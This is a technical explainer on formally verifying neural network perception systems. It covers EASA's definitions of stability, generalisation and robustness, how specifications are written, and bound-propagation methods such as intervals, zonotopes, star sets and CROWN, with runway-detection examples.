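# Formal Validation of Stability, Generalisation and Robustness in Neural Network Perception

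## Perception networks and the three properties to be checked

A perception network is a trained neural network that maps sensor data, usually a camera image, to a label, a box, a mask (a pixel-by-pixel outline) or a measurement. Cars use them to find pedestrians, hospitals use them to find tumours, and aircraft makers would like to use them to find runways. Engineers usually judge a perception network by its score on a test set of labelled images not used in training. Formal validation aims for a stronger result, either a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set or a statistical bound on how often it fails.

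Most of this work concerns three properties. Stability means, roughly, that small changes have small effects. Generalisation means that performance carries over from the training images to new ones, and robustness means that performance holds up in bad conditions. The meanings of these words overlap in ordinary speech and in technical standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines them more carefully than most in its Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), which is guidance issued ahead of any binding rules.

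### The network as a function

A perception network might process images from a camera in the nose of an aircraft on its landing approach. Each colour image has 640 × 480 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, so the network receives 921,600 numbers between 0 and 1. It returns seven numbers. Two are scores for "runway" and "no runway", and the network assigns the label with the larger score. Four give the edges of a box around the runway in the image, and the last is the distance to the start of the runway in metres.

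Mathematically the network is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^{n}\to\mathbb{R}^{m}$, here with $n=921{,}600$ and $m=7$. It consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of constants $b$, and (except for the last layer) sets every negative result to zero. That last operation has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. With $L$ layers and $h_0=x$,

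$$h_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_{k-1}+b_k)\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,L-1,\qquad f(x)=W_L h_{L-1}+b_L .$$

Training sets the weights and constants. The formula also covers convolution, the standard operation of image networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights recur across the image and all other entries are zero. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so $f$ is linear (plus a constant) wherever the same units are active. Many proof methods depend on this.

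Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network with two inputs and three ReLU units computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, and the first adds $x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1$ is larger. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights. The altered network outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

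### What a test set leaves out

Anyone who tested the altered network on those three inputs would conclude that it computes the maximum with an error of at most about 0.2. But for the input (−5, −3), all three of its ReLU units output zero, so the network returns 0.07, the constant of the last layer, instead of the correct answer, −3. The three tests did not reveal this error because all three inputs were positive.

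A test set of runway images has the same weakness on a far larger scale. If every eight-bit brightness value in a single test photograph can move up or down by at most one step, a change no pilot would notice, there are up to $3^{921{,}600}$ possible images, a number with about 440,000 digits. Passing a test shows that the network is correct on one of them. It may also support a statistical estimate about images in general, if the test images were drawn independently from the conditions of real flight, but it does not show whether the network is correct on any particular untested image.

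Proving that a perception network is correct is difficult because, as Bollig points out, nobody can define mathematically which pixel arrays show a dog. Such a definition would make the network largely unnecessary. A proof therefore has to concern a property we can state without first solving perception. Stability is the easiest case, because it only requires comparing the network's outputs with each other. Generalisation requires labelled data. Robustness requires a condition on the output, which engineers usually take from the known label of a reference image.

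### Stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model

EASA uses the word stability for two different things. A learning algorithm is stable if the network it produces does not change much when the training data change slightly. EASA gives no formula for this, but a common way to write it is as follows. Let $S$ be a training set, $S'$ the same set with one image replaced, and $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ the networks that the algorithm produces from them. The algorithm is stable with constant $\beta$ if, for all such pairs and every input $x$ in the operational domain,

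$$\|f_S(x)-f_{S'}(x)\|\le\beta .$$

The double bars denote size, for instance the largest change in any single output. Besides replaced images, EASA lists five possible sources of instability: noise in the training data, labelling errors, the random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of training settings.

Stability of the trained model concerns one finished network. Its weights are fixed and only the input varies. EASA's formula, with $\varepsilon$ for the size of the input change and $\tau$ for the tolerated output change, is

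$$\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\tau .$$

For the runway camera this might read: if no brightness value changes by more than one step, the distance changes by less than 5 metres. The typical disturbance that EASA has in mind is sensor noise, and it wants the property verified throughout the operational domain, the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. (EASA's own name for this range is the operational design domain, and it keeps "operational domain" for the aircraft system as a whole. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, warn.)

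Neither kind of stability implies the other. Suppose an algorithm always returns a network that outputs the distance label of the first training image, whatever the input. Each such network is perfectly stable because its output never changes. But if that first image, taken 1,000 metres from the runway, is replaced with one taken at 2,000 metres, every output doubles, so the algorithm is unstable. Conversely, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly stable, even if that network is unstable.

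### Generalisation

EASA describes generalisation as the ability of a learning algorithm to produce models that perform well on unseen data, and it adds that the unseen data must come from the same distribution as the training data. The measurable quantity is the generalisation gap. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report of EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, treat the network as an approximation of a true function $f^*$, which would give the correct answer for every image. For an error measure $m$, say the distance error in metres, and a training set $S$ of $N$ images, the error on the training data is

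$$E_{\text{in}}=\frac1N\sum_{x\in S} m\big(f(x),f^*(x)\big).$$

The expected error on new data, $E_{\text{out}}$, is the average of the same quantity over the distribution $\mathcal D$ of images the network receives in operation. The gap is $G=|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|$.

EASA's definition requires good performance on unseen data, so both the gap and the training error must be small. A small gap alone is not enough, because a network that outputs 1,000 metres for every image is about equally wrong on training data and unseen data, which makes its gap close to zero.

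Nor does a small gap bring stability with it, because the gap is built from averages. Let the aircraft stand exactly 1,000 metres from the runway, let $x$ be the overall brightness of the scene on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that all brightnesses are equally likely. Consider the network

$$f(x)=1000+300{,}000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.499)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)\big].$$

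The network outputs the correct 1,000 metres everywhere except between brightnesses of 0.499 and 0.501, where the output spikes to 1,300 metres and falls back. The average error over all brightnesses is 0.3 metres. The probability that a hundred random training images all miss the spike is about 82%. In that case, the training error is zero and the generalisation gap is 0.3 metres, which almost any engineer would accept. Yet changing the brightness from 0.499 to 0.5 moves the output by 300 metres.

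### Robustness

In EASA's broad definition, robustness is the ability of a system to keep up its performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the machine-learning component EASA divides this into generalisation and "robustness in adverse conditions", and it is the narrower sense that people usually mean when they speak of a robust network. If $A$ is the set of adverse inputs and $Y(x)$ the set of acceptable outputs for input $x$, then the network is robust on $A$ if

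$$f(x)\in Y(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in A .$$

EASA's list of adverse inputs includes edge cases, which are rare in one parameter of the operational domain (such as a sun just above the horizon), and corner cases, which are rare in at least two parameters at once (such as a low sun over a snow-covered runway). It also includes singular points (where a function stops being well-behaved), inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered.

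A network can be stable and generalise perfectly without being robust. Suppose the aircraft stays at 1,000 metres and the network computes $g(x)=1000+2000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2-x)$, where $x$ is brightness. A brightness change of 0.001 changes the output by at most 2 metres. If all images in training and in the assumed distribution show daylight, with $x$ at least 0.2, the error is zero on both, and so is the gap between the two errors. After dark, at $x=0$, the output is 1,400 metres, and it stays close to 1,400 under small disturbances. Conversely, a network may provably meet its requirement on every slight alteration of one photograph and still be wrong about most new photographs.

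EASA's categories of stability and robustness overlap. EASA classifies adversarial inputs under robustness, but it describes an adversarial attack as a search for small input changes that cause large output changes. When these changes are below $\varepsilon$, they violate the stability formula, which covers all changes of that size, whether they come from sensor noise or from an attacker. A proof of the stability formula therefore rules out large output changes from such attacks, although it does not show that the original output was right.

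This may be why the international standards use one word, "robustness", for both properties. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, compares EASA's terms with those of the standards. ISO/IEC 24029-1, a standard on the robustness of neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", ordinary or adverse. The consortium found no proper definition of the stability of an algorithm in the ISO/IEC documents. An engineer who reports "robustness to sensor noise" under ISO/IEC 24029 is reporting what EASA would call stability of the trained model. EASA's separation is more useful for choosing a method, because checking a network against noise around ordinary images and checking it against a snowstorm require different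 input sets and often different tools.

EASA considers formal methods promising for assessing robustness but notes that so far they appear limited to local evaluations, around one input at a time. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* used them to check the stability and robustness of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings, and identified scalability as the open problem.

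### Three kinds of guarantee

Two guarantees about the same network can look alike and differ greatly in strength. The strongest kind covers every input in a set $X$:

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for all }x\in X .$$

The guarantee holds for every image in $X$, even the worst one an opponent could pick, and does not depend on probability. It does not cover images outside $X$, and $X$ may be only a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph.

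A weaker guarantee covers most inputs from a distribution:

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(x)\in Y\big]\ge 1-p .$$

The spike network above satisfies this condition with $p=0.2\%$ if $Y$ contains only the correct distance, but it fails the guarantee that covers all inputs. The exceptions may also cluster, so a network that fails on one image in a thousand may fail on every image of one particular airport. The condition also does not cover images chosen by an attacker, because they are not drawn from $\mathcal D$. Cima and colleagues consider conditions of this type that require a trained network and the version converted for the aircraft's computer to agree on most operating inputs, or to differ little on average.

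In practice nobody knows $\mathcal D$. Engineers have a sample of images from it, and any number they compute depends on which images they happened to get. That leads to a guarantee with a stated confidence over the sample. For the generalisation gap, EASA writes it as a probability over possible training sets, in the form

$$P_{S\sim\mathcal D^N}\big[G<\gamma\big]>1-\delta ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the tolerated gap and $1-\delta$ the confidence. The simplest case comes from testing. If a network passes on 3,000 independently drawn images without a failure, one can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%, because a network with a higher rate would get through such a test less than 5% of the time. The 0.1% refers to images in flight. The 5% refers to the test campaign, which may have drawn a lucky sample. Extra caution about one does not cancel a weakness in the other,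 and both figures lose their meaning if the 3,000 images are consecutive frames from a single landing.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network meets a specification, which requires every input in a set $X$ to produce an output in a set $Y$. It returns "proved" if it shows that the specification holds, "refuted" if it finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$), and "unknown" if it does neither.

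A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness matters because users have no quick way to check a verdict of "proved", whereas they can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A program that tries a million random inputs and prints "proved" when none of them fails is unsound, even if it is usually right. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

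A verifier is complete if it would always reach a definite answer, given enough time. Suppose both inputs to Bollig's exact maximum network lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1, which is true. A simple method that is sound but incomplete computes the range of each unit separately. It finds that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ each lie between 0 and 1 and that $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is 0, so it can only bound the output between 0 and 2 and returns "unknown". The bound is too loose because it does not account for the fact that the first two units cannot both be large at once. A complete method splits the problem into two cases. Where $x_1\ge x_2$, the output is $(x_1-x_2)+x_2=x_1$, and where $x_1<x_2$, it is $x_2$. Neither exceeds 1, so the method returns "proved".

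The same splitting works in principle for every ReLU network, because $N$ units have at most $2^N$ patterns of active and inactive units, and each pattern leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve. Three units have at most eight patterns, but an image network can have millions of units. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore also return "unknown", and often does on large networks. This result is not evidence that the network is faulty or that it is safe.

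## Turning a requirement into a statement a program can check

An engineer may require that a camera system keep finding the runway despite sensor noise. A verifier cannot check that sentence directly because it needs a set of inputs and an output condition, which defines the acceptable outputs. Engineers usually build the input set, called the perturbation set, around an anchor, an image whose correct answer they know. The set contains every version of the anchor altered in some stated way. If the network's outputs meet the condition for every image in the set, the network is locally robust at that anchor.

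### Anchors and perturbation sets

Anchors usually come from the test set, and how people choose them limits what the results mean. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) tested their verifier for object detectors on random samples of 50 images per dataset, all of which the detector already handled correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective benchmark from the field's yearly contest. It uses small colour photographs, and its designers removed every image that a fast standard method could already verify. This makes for a good contest, but the share of images proved robust on this benchmark can't be used to estimate the share in operation.

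The most common perturbation set lets every entry of the image move independently by up to $\varepsilon$. It is called the $L_\infty$ ball. The $L_2$ ball limits the total change instead:

$$B_\infty(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x:\ |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\},$$

$$B_2(x_0,\varepsilon)=\Big\{x:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-x_{0,i})^2}\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. With $\varepsilon=2/255$, an eight-bit entry can stay the same or move one or two steps up or down, so it has five possible values. The $L_\infty$ ball therefore contains $5^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{2147}$ (somewhat fewer if parts of the image are nearly black or white).

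The smallest $L_2$ ball around the same image that contains all of these has a radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, about 0.43. It also contains images in which only one entry has changed, by 0.43, or 110 brightness steps. So the $L_\infty$ ball is the better model of faint noise across the whole sensor, while the $L_2$ ball also allows a strong disturbance in a few pixels.

A per-pixel box gives each entry its own limits:

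$$\{x:\ l_i\le x_i\le u_i\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Setting $l_i=u_i$ fixes an entry. In the contest's benchmark for the image classifier VGG-16, some specifications let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary. Another benchmark uses boxes to represent camera motion. Each box allows every pixel to range from the darkest to the brightest value it takes while the camera shifts by up to a hundredth of a millimetre. The box contains every image from that movement. It also contains images whose neighbouring pixels come from different camera positions. A proof for the box therefore covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera could take.

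In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe input sets in a way that avoids some of these mixtures. Each image in the set has the form $x_0+\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are fixed images called generators and the numbers $\alpha_i$ satisfy linear constraints. Brightening the whole image evenly takes one generator, an image with the value 1 everywhere. The $L_\infty$ ball takes one generator for each entry of the image.

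A proof is usually easier when fewer things can vary independently. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) checked a small runway detector on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport. When the brightness of the whole image changed by 0.008, they could guarantee an acceptable box on 66.7% of the images. When every pixel value varied independently, they could do so on only 27.8%, even though the noise level was ten times smaller. If the images use the usual scale from 0 to 1, that noise level is a fifth of one eight-bit brightness step, so the perturbation set contains no eight-bit image except the original.

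### Output conditions

For a classifier with correct class $c$, the score of $c$ must beat every other score:

$$f_c(x)-f_j(x)>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne c .$$

The smallest of these differences is the margin. With ten classes the condition consists of nine inequalities.

For a regressor, which outputs a measurement, the condition is an error band, $|f(x)-y|\le\tau$. This expresses robustness if $y$ is the true distance to the runway, but only stability if $y$ is the network's own output at the anchor. A narrower band gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to prove. In *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a study of networks that locate key points on an airplane, the looseness of the verifier's bounds affected the result more when the error limits were stricter. A specification for a regressor can also do without an anchor. Collins Aerospace supplied the contest with such specifications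 for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. They require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

A segmenter labels every pixel, so the classifier's condition applies at each pixel $p$ with its correct class $c(p)$:

$$f_{p,c(p)}(x)>f_{p,j}(x)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and every } j\ne c(p).$$

For a 640 × 480 image and 20 classes, that comes to 5.8 million inequalities. Requiring all of them to hold is also too strict for most purposes, since a slight disturbance can harmlessly move the outline of a runway by one pixel. A weaker condition requires, say, 99% of the pixels to be correct, which a verifier can establish by proving that many pixels correct one at a time.

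Conditions for a detector vary more between authors. Brückner and colleagues require the detector to output exactly one box $b$, which must have the correct class with a score above a threshold and overlap the true box $g$ sufficiently. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one box of the right class with enough overlap. This condition rules out a missed runway but allows the detector to report a second runway that does not exist.

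### Overlap when the corners are intervals

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b\cap g)}{\mathrm{area}(b)+\mathrm{area}(g)-\mathrm{area}(b\cap g)} .$$

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Detectors often have to reach 0.5.

A verifier that bounds the network's outputs over a perturbation set produces an interval for each edge of the predicted box. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, the left and bottom edges of the predicted box lie between −1 and 1, and the right and top edges lie between 9 and 11. The simplest approach bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. The intersection has an area of at least 8 × 8 = 64, and the predicted box has an area of at most 12 × 12 = 144. The IoU is therefore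 at least 64/(100 + 144 − 64), or about 0.36, which is too low to prove that it meets a threshold of 0.5.

This bound is too pessimistic because no single box has both the smallest intersection and the largest area. Cohen and colleagues observed that the IoU rises whenever one edge moves towards its true position while the others stay fixed. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to compare. Here the worst is the small box from 1 to 9, with an IoU of 0.64, so the condition holds. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the bound drops to 0. On the runway images, with noise of 0.0004 and the same edge intervals, the simple formula certified 25.0% of the boxes and the exact one certified 97.2%.

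Even the exact formula can be pessimistic if the intervals discard information. Widely used detectors such as YOLO start from preset boxes and predict corrections to their centre, width and height. Suppose the centre lies between 4.5 and 5.5 in each direction and the width and height between 9 and 11. The edges have the same intervals as before, but the box from 1 to 9 is impossible because its width is only 8. Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on centre and size and show that the highest and lowest IoU must occur among 169 candidate boxes. In this example, keeping those limits raises the guaranteed IoU from 0.64 to 0.81.

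The scores are intervals too, so it may be unclear which box the detector will select. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the higher score. Brückner and colleagues therefore check every box that might score highest.

### Why removing duplicates is hard to encode

A detector typically finds the same object many times. Non-maximum suppression, a program that runs after the network, removes the duplicates. As *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes it, the program discards boxes with low scores, keeps the box with the highest remaining score, and deletes the others that overlap it too much. It repeats the last two steps until no boxes are left. In the version that Liu and colleagues verify, a box can only delete others of its own class.

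The contest's YOLO benchmark skips this step and requires only that some box in the raw output be good. This requirement can hold even when the final output has no good box, because suppression can delete it. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 horizontally, and two predicted boxes of the same height and class run from 2 to 12 and from 4 to 14, with scores of 0.80 and 0.81. The first has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box and the second only 0.43. Their IoU with each other is 0.67, so a program that deletes duplicates whose IoU is above 0.5 keeps the second box and deletes the first, which was the good one. If the second box had scored 0.79, the program would have kept the first instead.

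A verifier has to account for every such reversal. The benchmark's network divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, so there are 845 boxes and 356,590 pairs. For each pair, the order of the scores may be uncertain, and the overlap is now between two uncertain boxes rather than an uncertain box and the fixed true one. Liu and colleagues encode the step as an optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for the comparisons and products of coordinates for the areas. For each box, a solver looks for the worst overlap that the box, or any rival that could displace it, could have with the true box. This part is a proof, but it relies on network output ranges that come from random sampling, so the overall guarantee is only probabilistic. They are sampled because computing guaranteed ranges for a full-size YOLO network could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.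 Brückner and colleagues leave scenes with several objects to future work. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models.

### Writing the specification down

Verifiers read the network and the specification from separate files. The network usually comes as an ONNX file (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lists its operations, the connections between them and the weights. The specification comes in a language called VNN-LIB. It describes a counterexample, so the verifier has proved the property if it shows that no input fits the description. For a 32 × 32 colour image and three classes, of which class 0 is correct, the main part looks like this:

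```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))
(assert (>= X[0,0,0,0] 0.4941))
(assert (<= X[0,0,0,0] 0.5099))
...
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The two lines with numbers keep one entry within 2/255 of its original value, and the dots stand for 6,142 similar lines. The last assertion requires class 1 or class 2 to score at least as high as class 0.

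This is version 2.0 of the language, announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory and lists the faults of version 1.0, which had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible dialects. Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output, did not say what kind of numbers the network used, and had no precise rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem. Version 2.0 fixes these faults. It also lets a specification refer to values in hidden layers, and a network can take an image together with other data and return boxes as well as class scores. Writing `real` instead of `float32` lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute,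 so Roy and colleagues specify what any such definition must provide and build the language on that.

In version 2.0, one specification can include several networks. EASA's stability formula compares the outputs for two images, $x$ and $x'$, so if neither image is fixed, the specification needs two copies of the network. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into a new ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. Version 2.0 has one keyword for declaring that two networks are equal and another for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as an original and its compressed version. In the 2026 contest, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification, though verifiers fell back on version 1.0 when a specification contained constructs they did not support.

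The language has no division, minimum or maximum. To require an IoU of at least 0.5, an author has to write that the intersection is at least half the union, and handle separately the cases where different edges bound the intersection.

### Images between the anchors

A specification with two free images could in principle cover the whole operational domain without any anchors. This works for some small networks, such as the contest's controllers with two to six inputs, where the specification covers the entire bounded range of states. For images, almost everyone instead uses small sets around anchors. Critics object that the requirement concerned all runway images, including those between the anchors.

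Ten thousand anchors with a radius of 2/255 cover at most $10^{2151}$ of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible eight-bit colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since nearly all of the uncovered images are meaningless static. But even the next frame of the same landing usually differs from the one before by more than 2/255 in many pixels, so it lies outside the proved set.

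Results at one anchor can also be a poor guide to another. Cohen and colleagues applied the same brightness change of 0.002 to images along a single approach. For some the guaranteed overlap hardly suffered, but for an image taken far from the runway it fell to 0.34. Anchors from the last part of the approach alone would have hidden this. (The true overlap may be better than 0.34, because the method that bounded the edges is not exact.)

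More anchors help, but they never prove that the network is locally robust at every image it will receive. They can support the same kind of statistical claim as a test campaign if engineers draw them at random from real operation and do not filter them. If the proof succeeds at each of 300 such anchors, this shows with 95% confidence that the network is locally robust at 99% or more of the images it will receive.

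### Counterexamples that are not errors

A specification can also forbid outputs that an expert would accept. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered until the network read it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so the network's answer is reasonable, but the specification counts it as a violation.

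To measure how often this happens, they let an expert assign several labels to an image and called a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer was among them. Since no expert could inspect thousands of images, nine other networks voted on the digit images instead, and a label counted if at least three chose it. For one digit classifier, with $\varepsilon=0.03$, the vote marked 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives. The researchers checked all 695, rejected 13 of the 48 and found 44 that the vote had missed, for a total of 79 false positives, or 11%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the same procedure found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 6%. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, but the vote was a poor substitute for a person, since it caught fewer than half of the false positives in either case.

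Afzal and colleagues also changed the output condition. If $E$ is the set of labels that the group of networks accepts for the anchor, the network's answer must stay within $E$:

$$\max_{j\in E} f_j(x)>\max_{i\notin E} f_i(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the perturbation set}.$$

For the same digit classifier, false positives fell to 22 out of 682 counterexamples, and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. However, the new condition lets a network switch freely between the accepted labels. If the anchor could be a 4 or a 9, the condition accepts 9 even for an altered image that is plainly a 4.

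The opposite mistake is more dangerous because no counterexample exposes it. If the perturbation set is so large that it includes images of a different object, and the condition requires the anchor's label for every image in the set, then a proof of the condition guarantees that the network mislabels those images.

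## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

A verifier can prove an output condition, such as a margin above 0, using a guaranteed bound on the output over the perturbation set, provided the bound falls on the right side of the threshold. It does not need the output's exact range. Bound propagation computes such bounds layer by layer from the bounds on the input.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and

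$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The specification $f\le 2.5$ holds. If both units are active, $f=2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, $f$ equals $z_1$ or $z_2$, again at most 2, and if neither is, $f=0$. The true range is therefore 0 to 2. Checking every pattern of active units is feasible for two units but not for thousands, so most methods replace the ReLU with a simpler approximation that encloses it, which loosens the bounds.

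### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every value in the network. For a linear layer $Wx+b$, let $W^+$ contain the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new limits are

$$l'=W^+l+W^-u+b,\qquad u'=W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

because a sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every value with a negative weight is at its lower limit. A ReLU turns the limits $l$ and $u$ into $\max(l,0)$ and $\max(u,0)$.

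In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and $f$ lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 exceeds 2.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

As with Bollig's maximum network, the bound is loose because the two units cannot both be large at once. The first outputs 2 only for the input (1, 1), and the second only for (1, −1). Interval bounds can also be loose without a ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, add the same $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly. The sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

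The excess can multiply from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds with intervals in two networks that classify digits, the lower limit on the output changed by 5.6 in the 256×4 network and by 792 in the deeper 256×6 network.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves the connection between values by writing all of them in terms of the same noise terms $e_i$, each between −1 and 1:

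$$z=c+\sum_i g_i e_i .$$

A linear layer changes the centre $c$ to $Wc+b$ and each coefficient vector $g_i$ to $Wg_i$, with no loss of precision. In the example, $e_1=x_1$ and $e_2=x_2$, so $z_1=e_1+e_2$ and $z_2=e_1-e_2$. The bounds of any value are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between −2 and 2.

If $l\ge 0$, a ReLU leaves the value unchanged, and if $u\le 0$, it outputs zero. Both cases are exact. The difficulty is the undecided ReLU, with $l<0<u$, whose graph has a bend. A zonotope encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$ and uses a new noise term for the position between them:

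$$y=\lambda z+\mu+\mu\,e_{\text{new}},\qquad \mu=-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda l .$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are 0.5. The two outputs are

$$y_1=0.5(e_1+e_2)+0.5+0.5e_3,\qquad y_2=0.5(e_1-e_2)+0.5+0.5e_4,$$

and their sum is $f=1+e_1+0.5e_3+0.5e_4$, which lies between −1 and 3. The terms in $e_2$ cancel, which is why the upper limit drops from 4 to 3. The lower limit is worse than the interval method's 0, so it pays to compute both and keep the better limit on each side.

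*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepZ, a verifier that uses this idea and extends it to curved activation functions.

### Star sets

Tumlin and colleagues use star sets as the input sets in NNV3. A star set is an anchor image plus generators whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. A linear layer transforms the anchor and the generators but leaves the constraints unchanged.

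For an undecided ReLU, the approximate version adds its output $y$ as a new coefficient with three constraints:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

They describe a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU, and it has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a solver for such programs finds the limits of the output by minimising and maximising $f$. In the example, these limits are 0 and 3. The maximum occurs at $x=(1,0)$, where both units receive 1 and can each output 1.5 within the triangle.

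The exact version splits the set in two at every undecided ReLU, one part with $z\ge 0$ and $y=z$, the other with $z\le 0$ and $y=0$. In the example, the four resulting sets give the true range, 0 to 2. With $N$ undecided units, there can be $2^N$ sets.

### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

Two closely related methods avoid the linear programs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly. Both use the triangle's upper side but keep only one line below the ReLU:

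$$\alpha z\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The calculation runs backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on $f$, the method takes the expression for $f$ in terms of the last ReLU outputs and replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then inserts the formula of the linear layer before, collects terms, and continues until only the inputs remain. In the example both coefficients are 1 and the upper line is $0.5z+1$, so

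$$f\le(0.5z_1+1)+(0.5z_2+1)=0.5(x_1+x_2)+0.5(x_1-x_2)+2=x_1+2\le 3 .$$

At the end there is always a linear function $a\cdot x+d$ of the inputs, and its maximum over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ needs no solver. It is

$$a\cdot x_0+d+\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|$$

for the $L_\infty$ ball, and for the $L_2$ ball $\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$ replaces the sum.

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the method must first bound every hidden unit, starting from the first layer and using a separate backward pass for each unit. Bounding a margin $f_c-f_j$ directly, by subtracting the two rows of weights in the last layer, is also better than bounding the two scores separately, because the separate scores could take their worst values at different images.

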